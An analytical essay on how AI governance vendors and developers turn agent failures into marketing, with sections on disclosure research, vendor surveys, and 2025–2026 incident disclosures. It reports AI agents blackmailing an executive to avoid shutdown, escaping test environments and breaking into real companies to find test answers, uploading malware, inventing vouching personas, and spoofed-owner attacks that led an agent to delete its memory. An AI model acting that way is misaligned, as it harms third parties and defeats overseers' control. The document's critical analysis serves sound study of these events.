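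Disclosure may also put pressure on a buyer in a sales meeting. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports experiments in which people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow his advice because refusing would have implied that they thought he was dishonest. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or when the disclosure came from someone else. An office manager might trust a vendor's representative less after he tells her he earns commission, but still find it harder to say no. She would feel less pressure reading a report at her desk.

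### When disclosure helps

The coin experiment left out several things that might restrain a real vendor. The advisers couldn't avoid the conflict of interest, they had no reputation to protect, and nobody could punish them for bad advice. Later studies changed some of these conditions and got better results.

In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. When they would have to disclose it, more of them avoided it, and their advice became less biased. Disclosure helped by changing advisers' incentives before they gave any advice. Apollo Research avoids a conflict by refusing payment that depends on the result of an evaluation. A governance vendor has less choice, because its conflict comes from the product it sells. It could still pay an outside laboratory to run the test and agree in advance to publish whatever the laboratory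 finds.

In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could punish the adviser. Members of the public can do little more than stop believing a company. Corporate buyers can also cancel a contract or warn other companies, but they first have to discover that the vendor exaggerated, which is difficult without knowing how often agents misbehave.

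In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosing a conflict of interest led advisers to give less biased advice in settings where they were expected to put their clients first, such as medicine, apparently because it reminded them of that duty. Security researchers also have some professional norms, such as telling a company about a weakness before making it public, but they have no equally firm rule about reporting how many tests found nothing.

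Disclosing a vendor's financial interest can make readers more cautious, even if it doesn't change how the vendor behaves, but it can also lead them to discount good evidence. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) asked 269 American physicians to judge summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigor and funding source. The physicians could tell the rigorous trials from the weak ones. But they were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when its maker had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had, and they discounted industry-funded trials just as much when the trials were rigorous as when they were weak.

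In the terms of research on false news, the physicians kept their discernment but became more sceptical of everything the industry had paid for. If corporate buyers react the same way, they will believe a vendor that runs a careful test more than one that runs a careless test, but less than a government tester that did the same work.

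## Whether alarm sells the vendor's product

After an alarming test, even one run by someone else, governance vendors often offer a control that they say would have stopped the agent. Research on fear appeals suggests this could work, because a frightening message is more persuasive when it also claims that the remedy is effective. There is much less evidence about whether such a pitch brings in customers, or whether those customers go to the company that raised the alarm.

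### How a failure becomes a sales pitch

After Irregular tested office agents, Aguardic listed the controls it thought would have prevented the failures. For example, an agent that drafts LinkedIn posts shouldn't have access to stored passwords, and software should check each post before it goes out. Aguardic acknowledged that none of this needed new technology, and readers can use much of the advice without buying anything.

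However, Aguardic called the agents' tasks benign without mentioning that the testers had encouraged the agents to find creative ways around obstacles. It recommended checking outgoing content on the same principle as data loss prevention software, which the agents had evaded, but offered no test of its own controls against the same agents.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that agents had reached real systems during tests, and vendors again used the disclosures in their marketing. Truyo's *The Anthropic Story* called them a "wake-up call", stressed that Anthropic had discovered its incidents only in a later review, and ended by recommending two Truyo products. Cyberhaven, another security vendor, stressed that monitoring had let OpenAI catch the problem, and concluded that every organisation running agents "should have this in place". Both vendors argued for more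 monitoring, although Truyo cited a case where it had failed and Cyberhaven one where it had worked. Both may be right, but they would probably have recommended monitoring whatever the incidents had shown.

Geordie AI's *After AISI, Anthropic, and OpenAI* was more informative. It reported that AISI had found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts, almost all by one model, and that AISI had given the agents hacking tasks and internet access and switched off some safeguards. It still told readers to "assume your agents will do more than you asked". That is a reasonable precaution, but tests of agents told to break into systems are weak evidence of how often a travel-booking agent will exceed its instructions.

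### What the *Agents of Chaos* researchers found

Vendors have also made heavy use of *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), an academic study that gave six agents email accounts, chat, file storage and the ability to run commands. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them, mostly by talking to them.

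The team described eleven failures. In one, an agent refused to give a stranger a Social Security number contained in an email, but forwarded the whole email, number included, when the stranger asked for the email instead. In another, a researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and opened a new private chat. The agent accepted the researcher as its owner and deleted its own memory files on request. It had detected the same trick in the original chat, where it could see that the user's ID number hadn't changed.

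In a separate case, the same agent agreed to keep a secret that a researcher had shared with it. She then pressed the agent to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed a "nuclear" option. After checking that she meant it, the agent wiped its own email set-up, but the email remained on the provider's website.

The team also described five cases in which the agents did not give in. They refused to forge an email's sender, alter stored messages or spread malicious instructions to other agents. Two agents rejected a false claim that someone had stolen their owner's accounts, but their reasoning was poor because they checked the claim by sending a question to the supposedly stolen account.

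Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious weaknesses existed, not to measure how common they were, and they did not record every unsuccessful attack. Their count of eleven failures out of sixteen cases is therefore not a failure rate.

### What vendors made of the study

VectorCertain (2026), which sells a system that checks agents' actions before they happen, announced in a press release that "38 Elite Researchers" had "Just Proved" its founding thesis. Kiteworks' *What Happens When You Give AI Agents Real Power* described several of the attacks accurately but omitted those that failed, and presented the company's data-security product as the answer.

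| Vendor's version | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|
| No safety defences held (VectorCertain) | Agents withstood the attacks in five cases |
| No amount of model improvement will help (VectorCertain) | Better engineering could probably fix some failures, while others may need a new design |
| Two agents were stuck in a loop for over an hour (VectorCertain) | The agents' exchange lasted at least nine days |
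| The missing foundation is a "governed data layer" (Kiteworks) | Agents lack a sound model of whom they serve, verifiable identity and reliable authentication |

The third row shows that not every error helped the vendor. VectorCertain also claimed that no defences held, but later in the same release it praised six cases in which agents behaved safely. It credited the researchers with the sentence "Effective containment requires controls that operate independently of the model", which it called its founding thesis. That sentence does not appear in the paper's abstract, discussion or conclusion.

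The researchers support part of the company's argument. They consider prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that an agent reads, a structural feature of language models rather than a fixable bug. That is a good reason to put some controls outside the model. But they also warn that the gap between what agents can do and what they understand "may not be resolvable through scaffolding alone", meaning the software around the model, which should worry sellers of external controls too. They suggest partly addressing the display-name trick by putting the owner's permanent ID number in the agent's instructions, which takes almost no effort.

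VectorCertain claimed that its product would have stopped every major type of failure in the study, but did not report rerunning the attacks. Its main evidence was that the product had not failed in 14,208 trials of other attacks. The release described the company's claims as "independently validated", although according to its notes, VectorCertain ran these trials itself. If the trials were independent of one another, they would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1 in 4,700 for those attacks. They would be weak evidence of how well the product stops new kinds of attack.

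Kiteworks combined the study with its own survey, which it said showed that 60% of organisations could not terminate a misbehaving agent. That figure seems to be the share without a "kill switch", since 40% reported having one, but an organisation without one may still be able to turn off the computer. VectorCertain, another vendor, repeated the 60% figure as evidence in its release.

Some of the exaggeration came from the researchers. They wrote in one passage that the agent had disabled its local email program, and in another that it had blown up its mail server. VectorCertain used the second, more dramatic version.

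### What "over half of UK firms" means

Vendors also commission surveys, which seem to supply the base rates that demonstrations lack. Cawley's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (2026) took its headline from a Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI agents. According to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), the survey questioned 685 chief information officers in eight countries. In Britain 53% said that an agent had broken company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries.

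The report doesn't include the number of British respondents or the survey question, so readers can't tell whether one badly worded email to a customer would count. Earlier surveys for Dataiku included 75 British respondents out of 600, according to IT Brief UK, and 102 out of 812, according to techtouchasia's *Dataiku* (2025). If the share was similar this time, about 86 British CIOs took part. Even if they were a random sample, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 42% to 64%. Britain would still be well above the average, but the figure might not be over half. Those earlier surveys covered only large companies, whereas most firms in Britain are small.

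The bigger problem is that the survey counted companies rather than agents, and a company with more agents has more chances to see one misbehave. The table assumes that every company has the same number of agents and that each agent has the same independent chance of breaking policy. It shows what that chance would have to be for 53% of companies to see at least one violation.

| Agents per company | Chance that any one agent breaks policy |
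|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3% |
| 100 | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% |

The same headline could therefore describe a common fault or a very rare one. Companies that monitor their agents closely will notice more violations, so a high figure could partly reflect good supervision. The News International took Britain's figure as a sign of poor governance, but the survey can't show whether poor governance or closer monitoring explains it.

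The wording matters too. In the same month, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reported an even higher figure from a survey by the research firm EMA. The two surveys may not conflict, because an agent can act beyond its intended scope without breaking a policy or affecting a customer.

Some surveys measure worry instead of incidents. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reported that 92% of security professionals were concerned about the impact of agents. Darktrace sells security software, but the article also appeared on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, where a reader could miss the note on who wrote it. Such surveys can also be circular, because a vendor's warnings may cause some of the worry that the vendor then presents as evidence of danger.

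### How one answer can become $10 billion

In *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained why estimates of total losses are especially easy to distort. If one person in a survey of 1,000 falsely claims to have lost $50,000 to cybercrime, the average loss per person rises by $50. When researchers scale that average up to a population of 200 million, the false answer adds $10 billion to the national total.

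Errors like this push the total up far more easily than down, because most people have lost nothing and nobody can report a loss below zero. A larger survey helps less than one might expect, because it also gives more people the chance to report a wildly inflated loss. Florêncio and Herley found that in some surveys, one or two people's answers accounted for most of the estimate.

Their criticism applies less to Dataiku's percentages, because one false "yes" among 86 people adds only about one percentage point, however dramatic the imagined incident. But false answers can still outnumber true ones when the event is rare. If 1% of companies had suffered a serious incident and 2% of the others wrongly said they had, about 3% would report one, three times the true figure.

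Totals for AI agents deserve more suspicion. Quinn's *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of 'Going Rogue'* reported an estimate by Gravitee, a software company that had polled 750 technology executives in Britain and the United States. Gravitee estimated that there were three million agents and that half were at risk. If both numbers came from scaling up the poll, each executive's answers stood for 4,000 agents on average, and a few executives who overestimated how many they had could have added many thousands to the total. The 1.5 million agents hadn't necessarily done anything wrong. Gravitee classed them as at risk because they lacked oversight, which governance products provide.

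### Whether frightened people buy protection

No known sales data link a governance vendor's demonstration to purchases of its product. Vendors may know how many enquiries follow a publication, but they have little reason to reveal a disappointing number. The closest evidence comes from real security breaches and drug advertising.

Investors seem to expect security scares to help the security industry. In *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (2004), Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan compared share prices after breach announcements with the prices predicted from the wider market. The breached companies lost 2.1% of their value over two days, while companies that developed security technology gained about 1.4%. These changes reflect investors' expectations of future profits, so they don't show whether customers bought more security products.

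Ordinary people may need a more personal reason to act. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (Mikhed and Vogan, 2015) studied the 2012 theft of taxpayers' data from South Carolina's revenue department. Many people whose data had been stolen quickly took up fraud protection, but those who had only been exposed to news of the breach hardly reacted. This suggests that a demonstration may sell little by itself, since it is usually news about somebody else's agents or about agents in an invented company. A vendor might do better by finding a fault in the buyer's own system, as many security firms do through free assessments.

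Corporate buyers could behave differently, because their job includes watching for threats that haven't yet reached the company. No known experiment has shown them a demonstration and then recorded what they bought.

Drug companies have long promoted problems along with their treatments. In disease-awareness advertising, a company describes a condition and encourages people to see a doctor, often without naming its drug. After the maker of terbinafine ran a campaign about fungal nail infections in the Netherlands, visits to doctors about the condition and prescriptions for the drug both increased, according to 't Jong, Stricker and Sturkenboom in *Marketing in the Lay Media and Prescriptions of Terbinafine in Primary Care* (2004).

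In *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants*, Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) examined what happens when such a patient sees a doctor. They had actors make 298 visits to American doctors. Some actors described the symptoms of major depression, and others described those of an adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to a setback. Drugs are seldom the obvious treatment for an adjustment disorder. The table shows how often the doctors prescribed an antidepressant.

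| What the actor asked for | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |
| Medicine in general | 76% | 39% |
| Paxil, an advertised brand | 53% | 55% |

Asking for medicine helped patients who probably needed it, but many who probably didn't need it also got it by asking. Alarm about agents could have the same effect. It may lead a bank that lets agents move money to finally buy the monitoring it needs, but it may also lead a small firm whose only agent schedules meetings to buy monitoring that costs more than any damage the agent could do.

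### Who gets the sale

A customer alarmed by one vendor's demonstration may buy from a competitor. Suppose 100 companies plan to buy agent monitoring, and 10 of them would choose the vendor that publishes the demonstration. If the alarm raises the number of buyers to 130 and every vendor keeps its share, the publisher gains three customers and its competitors gain 27. If the demonstration instead persuades buyers that the publisher is the most expert vendor, its share might rise from 10% to 15% with no growth in the market, and it would gain five customers from competitors.

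Shapiro (2018), in *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*, found that advertising for an antidepressant expanded the whole market more than it took customers from other brands. Advertising one brand also increased sales of its rivals. The study compared people living on either side of the borders between American television markets, who saw different amounts of antidepressant advertising.

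Agent monitoring may work similarly, since vendors can easily use one another's alarming findings. Irregular paid for a test that Aguardic used, and VectorCertain and Kiteworks (in *Your AI Agent Will Eventually Misbehave. Can You Stop It?*) both promoted their products with a study that neither had conducted. A vendor with few competitors gains more from growth in the market, while one in a crowded market has more reason to argue that only its own product works. VectorCertain's claim to be "the only company in the world" with the right kind of control fits the second strategy.

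A researcher could separate the two effects by randomly assigning buyers to read about a demonstration by a named vendor, the same account with a university as the author, or something unrelated. They would then choose between the vendor's product, a competitor's and no product. If both versions of the account increased purchases equally for all the vendors, alarm would be raising demand for this type of product in general. If the named vendor gained extra customers only when it was the author, the demonstration would also be raising demand for that vendor's product in particular.

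### The case for buying from the company that found the fault

Vendors can reply that selling a remedy for a problem they discovered is not suspicious, since firms learn how to prevent failures by studying them. The prospect of sales also leads vendors to fund tests that might not otherwise happen, since model developers have less reason to look for embarrassing faults in their own products.

Truyo also makes a good argument for independent monitoring. A company that relies entirely on a developer's safeguards has to trust the developer to notice and report their failures. Independent monitoring lets the company check for itself. The argument is strongest for a company that uses agents from several developers, each with its own logs and blind spots. But unless the company can inspect how well the monitoring product works, it has to trust the monitoring vendor instead.

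Finding a fault and fixing it also take different skills. *Agents of Chaos* describes how researchers stole a Social Security number by asking for the email that contained it, but that doesn't mean they could build a filter to stop the theft without blocking legitimate work. A filter that blocked every email containing such a number would have prevented the leak, but it would also have stopped the payroll department from doing its job. Before buying, a customer could ask the vendor to repeat its demonstration with the product switched on, add a few hundred ordinary tasks, and report how many attacks and how many legitimate tasks the product blocked.

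## When AI industry warnings are called marketing

Critics accuse model developers and governance vendors of using alarm to sell their products. When they call a warning "marketing", they may mean that the event never happened, that the company exaggerated its importance, or that the company benefited from publishing it. Each charge needs different evidence, because a company can profit from a true report and can exaggerate a real event.

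### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in the same style. The company withheld the full version because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It published a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Newspapers turned the decision into a story about an AI too dangerous to release.

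OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, but it needed money and recruits. It set up a for-profit arm the next month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing the results.

OpenAI replied that a company can't take back a model once it has released it, so it made sense to go slowly and watch for misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. By then, two researchers from Brown University had built and published their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing, even though OpenAI was still withholding the full model.

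Researchers at Cornell found that people considered GPT-2's text credible. Participants gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for a version about a quarter of its size. But in November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The headlines had exaggerated the model's danger, but the delay wasn't foolish, because OpenAI couldn't have known in February what people would do with the model.

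### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, an agent managing email at an invented company learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

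Anthropic presents itself as a careful developer, so the study helped its reputation and supported its case for more safety research. It also showed that competitors' models had the same fault, though Anthropic's own model tied for the worst result.

In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, objected mainly to the news coverage. He praised an article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt that called a *60 Minutes* report on the study highly misleading. Ng argued that skilled researchers had worked hard to push the model into blackmail, while viewers came away thinking that it had done so naturally. In July 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticised research on scheming AI more generally. They thought it relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and described models as if they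 had human motives.

Anthropic had already disclosed much of what Ng thought viewers were missing. It acknowledged that it had designed the scenario to leave the agent few other options and had seen no such behaviour in real use. It also released its code. In October 2025 Francesca Gomez published a test of the same scenario on ten models, with 66,600 runs. On average, the agents resorted to blackmail in about 39% of runs. When they could instead report their concerns through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to about 1%. The behaviour was reproducible, as Anthropic had claimed, but it depended heavily on the agent having no better option, which supports Ng.

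### The espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state and estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work.

Anthropic also advised security teams to use AI for defence and recommended Claude for this work. Its report therefore resembled a governance vendor's demonstration, except that Anthropic was recommending the product the attackers had used.

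Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate away open models, which anyone can download and run. Meta had released such models, so it had an interest too. Security researchers complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical clues that defenders normally share so that others can look for the same attackers.

Anthropic said it had notified the victims and the authorities. Its report included the unflattering detail that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery. But Anthropic had to correct one of its most impressive claims, that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. It changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

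Outsiders could confirm little, because Anthropic did not name the victims. The events of July 2026 made the report more plausible by showing that agents can carry out an intrusion from beginning to end. They did not show who was behind the 2025 campaign or how much of the work the AI did.

### How the 2026 intrusions became public

The first public account in 2026 came from a victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

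Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion by an unknown agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models did it |
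| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests |
| 4 August | OpenAI describes its models' part in AISI's incident and in tests run by Irregular |
| 5 August | Meta confirms that one of its models also broke into a company |
| September | Outside researchers report more activity by OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic discloses a fourth incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May |

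The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some people suspected Anthropic's disclosure was a publicity stunt. Constellation Research asked in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the disclosure was "real worry or marketing".

The evidence clearly contradicts the charge that the companies invented the events. Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The software developer Willison (2026), who kept a dated record of the incidents, noted that two other companies had confirmed parts of the story. One made the software whose flaw the models exploited to get out, and the other ran a service the agents used along the way.

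Hugging Face also benefited from the story. It said commercial models had refused to help it analyse the attack, so it had used an open model on its own computers. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the incident proved that AI safety needed openness and broad access to AI. These conclusions suit a company that hosts open models, but the break-in did happen.

OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and invited other security teams to apply for a programme that gives access to its models. In the company's fuller, less flattering account, staff had noticed an earlier escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents got out again two days later without anyone noticing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

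Outsiders know less about what happened inside OpenAI than about what happened at Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions while the company investigated, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI gave the groups only six days in its offices and let them examine only the attack on Hugging Face, not the agents' earlier attempts to escape.

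### Irregular's part in the real incidents

In March, Irregular had warned companies about agents in a simulated office. It had also been running tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes its cases to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected.

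In one scenario, Irregular gave its fictional target company a name that matched a real website. Models from more than one developer found the website and attacked it. OpenAI (2026) stressed that its model appeared to have exploited a basic weakness and hadn't made a sophisticated escape. A company trying to advertise its model's power would have little reason to say so.

Outside experts disagreed about how much to blame Irregular. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described cutting off internet access as one of the "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, was more forgiving and suggested that testers probably need new best practices. His firm also tests models for developers, so it would face the same criticism if one of its tests went wrong.

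Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Its March report on office agents said only "meaningful fraction of runs". The two tests were different, but Irregular gave a number only when it was reassuring and otherwise used vaguer, more alarming wording.

Irregular also argued that the later disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue. One badly chosen name did produce news stories about several developers, so counting headlines exaggerates the number of separate causes. But Irregular's summary understated how much had gone wrong. Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios. In one, Claude uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it.

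### How often the agents crossed the line

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a different test, in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and told them to break into a simulated network. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

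The report was embarrassing for AISI, which admitted that it hadn't told the agents what they weren't allowed to do online and had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. Willison thought the result was unsurprising under these conditions.

The published figures show how much the apparent frequency depends on which runs are counted.

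| Runs examined | Total | Runs with unauthorised action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review of its tests | 141,006 | 6 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | About 1 in 5 |
| AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 1 in 35 |
| AISI's test, five other models | 44 | 0 | None seen |

Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, while all the agents in AISI's test had access to it. AISI's runs also influenced one another, because some agents found and used accounts and messages that earlier agents had left. Someone could quote the first row to reassure the public or the second to frighten it, but neither gives the rate in ordinary use. AISI said it couldn't yet estimate how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

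### Whether the companies exaggerated

The best argument that the companies exaggerated is about how to interpret what happened. Thomas Ptacek, a security expert whom Willison quotes, believed that an open model from 2025 could have broken out in the same way with the right software around it. In his view, the incident surprised only people who had assumed that OpenAI's test environments were secure. Newport argued in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that OpenAI wants people to see the hacks as an inevitable result of more powerful AI. Ahmed (2026) similarly objected that the phrase "going rogue" poorly describes the companies' own failings. If these critics are right, the hacks are evidence of careless testing as much as of powerful models.

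However, several of the companies' first accounts made the incidents look less serious than they were. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's values, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew this explanation as too strong. It had rerun parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still took harmful actions unless the evidence was unmistakable.

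Later tests also cast doubt on Anthropic's most encouraging finding. In July, the company had emphasised that its newest model stopped the attack once it identified the target as real. When researchers reran that incident from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Outsiders found other incidents that the companies hadn't announced. Independent researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of code, in May. Google had known since July about Gemini's three intrusions, but confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked. It said they didn't need to be disclosed because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified its target as a real company. Google's silence suggests that it didn't see the intrusions as good advertising.

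Developers can play down some incidents of misbehaviour and dramatise others because nobody has settled what they must report, and critics can suspect them of either. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, a company spokesperson said that the field had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training, testing and use.

### Danger as an advertisement

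Ng argues that leading AI companies talk about danger, for instance by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, to make their technology seem extraordinarily powerful. He also thinks this talk has damaged public trust in AI. The same warning can promote a company and reduce trust if different audiences interpret it differently. For example, an investor may conclude that a model is powerful, while a parent concludes that it is unsafe. The company that gives the warning may also gain the attention while the whole industry loses trust.

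Ng cites surveys showing that many Americans distrust AI, but those surveys don't show that companies' warnings caused the distrust. People may also distrust AI because of job losses, faked videos or wrong answers, which Ng acknowledges are real problems.

Jones (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI are competing to see whose agents can go rogue*, mocked the two companies for competing to publicise their failures. But the intrusions were poor advertising in at least one respect. Ilia Kolochenko, a security company founder quoted in the article, said they did nothing to increase confidence that the companies could deploy AI safely.

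OpenAI deserves limited credit for its admission, because Hugging Face had already gone to the police and kept the logs. Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary, since the two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. But Irregular and its other customers knew about some of the same problems, so Anthropic might not have been able to keep them secret for long.

### Warnings as a strategy against rivals

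The New York Post made the strongest accusation about motive. Hussain (2026) reported in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* that the newspaper cited industry insiders who claimed OpenAI and Anthropic had oversold the incidents to pressure the US government into rules that would keep out competitors. Hussain added that the order of events looked like a well-organised publicity campaign.

The economic part of the argument is sound, because a large developer could benefit from a safety rule that it also had to obey. If a rule cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on complying, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half.

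ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives further reasons for suspicion. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and experts told the AP that the companies seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, argued that letting AI developers decide how they are governed is a more immediate danger than the destruction of humanity. Anthropic used its September report on the incidents to support slowing the development of the most advanced AI.

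The claim about timing is much weaker. Hugging Face started the sequence of disclosures without knowing that OpenAI was involved. Anthropic then searched its records because of OpenAI's admission, which explains why Anthropic's disclosure came nine days later. A campaign would also have needed cooperation from AISI, which was reporting its own mistakes.

The companies also took risks by disclosing the incidents. Lawmakers from both major US parties and law enforcement officials in several states called for more scrutiny. Rep. Ted Lieu's office pointed out on his website, in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), that a human who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony. A company that wants regulation may welcome rules that burden its rivals, but it gains nothing from being sued or prosecuted for its own break-in.

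NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing, which makes it harder to explain the warnings as a way of raising money quickly. Anthropic told the AP that it had been calling for regulation for years. This counts against the idea that it invented a policy to exploit the incidents, though it also means the incidents helped a cause it already supported.

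The Post's sources thought the companies had made too much of the hacks, whereas Sarah Shoker, who once led a team at OpenAI, worried that they were changing the subject. She told the AP that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms, such as military uses of AI. The AP's account of her argument includes uncontrolled hacking among the neglected problems.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called predictions of doom irresponsible and unscientific in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang also suspected the motives of the AI leaders who made them. His objection concerns forecasts, so it doesn't cast doubt on the intrusions, which had already happened. But a break-in by an agent looking for test answers doesn't show that AI will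 destroy humanity.

Huang has an interest too, because Nvidia would sell chips more slowly if AI developers slowed down. He also put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at 0%. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at exactly zero. He had been milder in August, when he said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

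Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, replied that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that executives expressed more fear in private than in public (Washington Times, 2026). His account is evidence that the executives are sincere, but they could still be wrong about the future.

Critics could test the charge about rivals by looking at who would have to obey the rules a company supports. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California law, SB 53, whose strictest duties apply only to developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors but not on most start-ups. The charge would be much stronger if Anthropic backed a costly licence for every developer.

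## What polls and experiments show about AI warnings

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of adults must have given both answers.

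### Why worry and distrust go together

A person who thinks AI could kill her has good reason to distrust the executives building it. If they say they share her fear but keep building it, she may trust them even less.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described a poll for the news site Politico on the executives' motives. About half of adults said AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products look powerful or important. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 24% had even some trust in AI leaders. The two polls had different respondents, but together they suggest that many Americans think the executives are sincere about the danger and still don't trust them.

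Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) found a similar split in opinions of Elon Musk. The polling firm recorded 1,087 adults answering questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April. It quoted Musk's claim that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. The warning impressed many of them, but a majority didn't trust him, and several pointed out that he was building the technology he warned about. If the firm asked its questions in the order it published them, people had just heard that Musk's chatbot had produced 1.8 million sexualised images of women, which probably lowered their trust in him.

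None of these polls can show whether warnings caused the worry. Warnings may frighten people, but people who were already worried may also pay more attention to them. Something else, such as fear of losing a job, could make people both worried and distrustful.

### How the question changes the answer

Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In Politico's poll three months later, 17% said it was almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. News reports rounded the 63% total up to about two-thirds.

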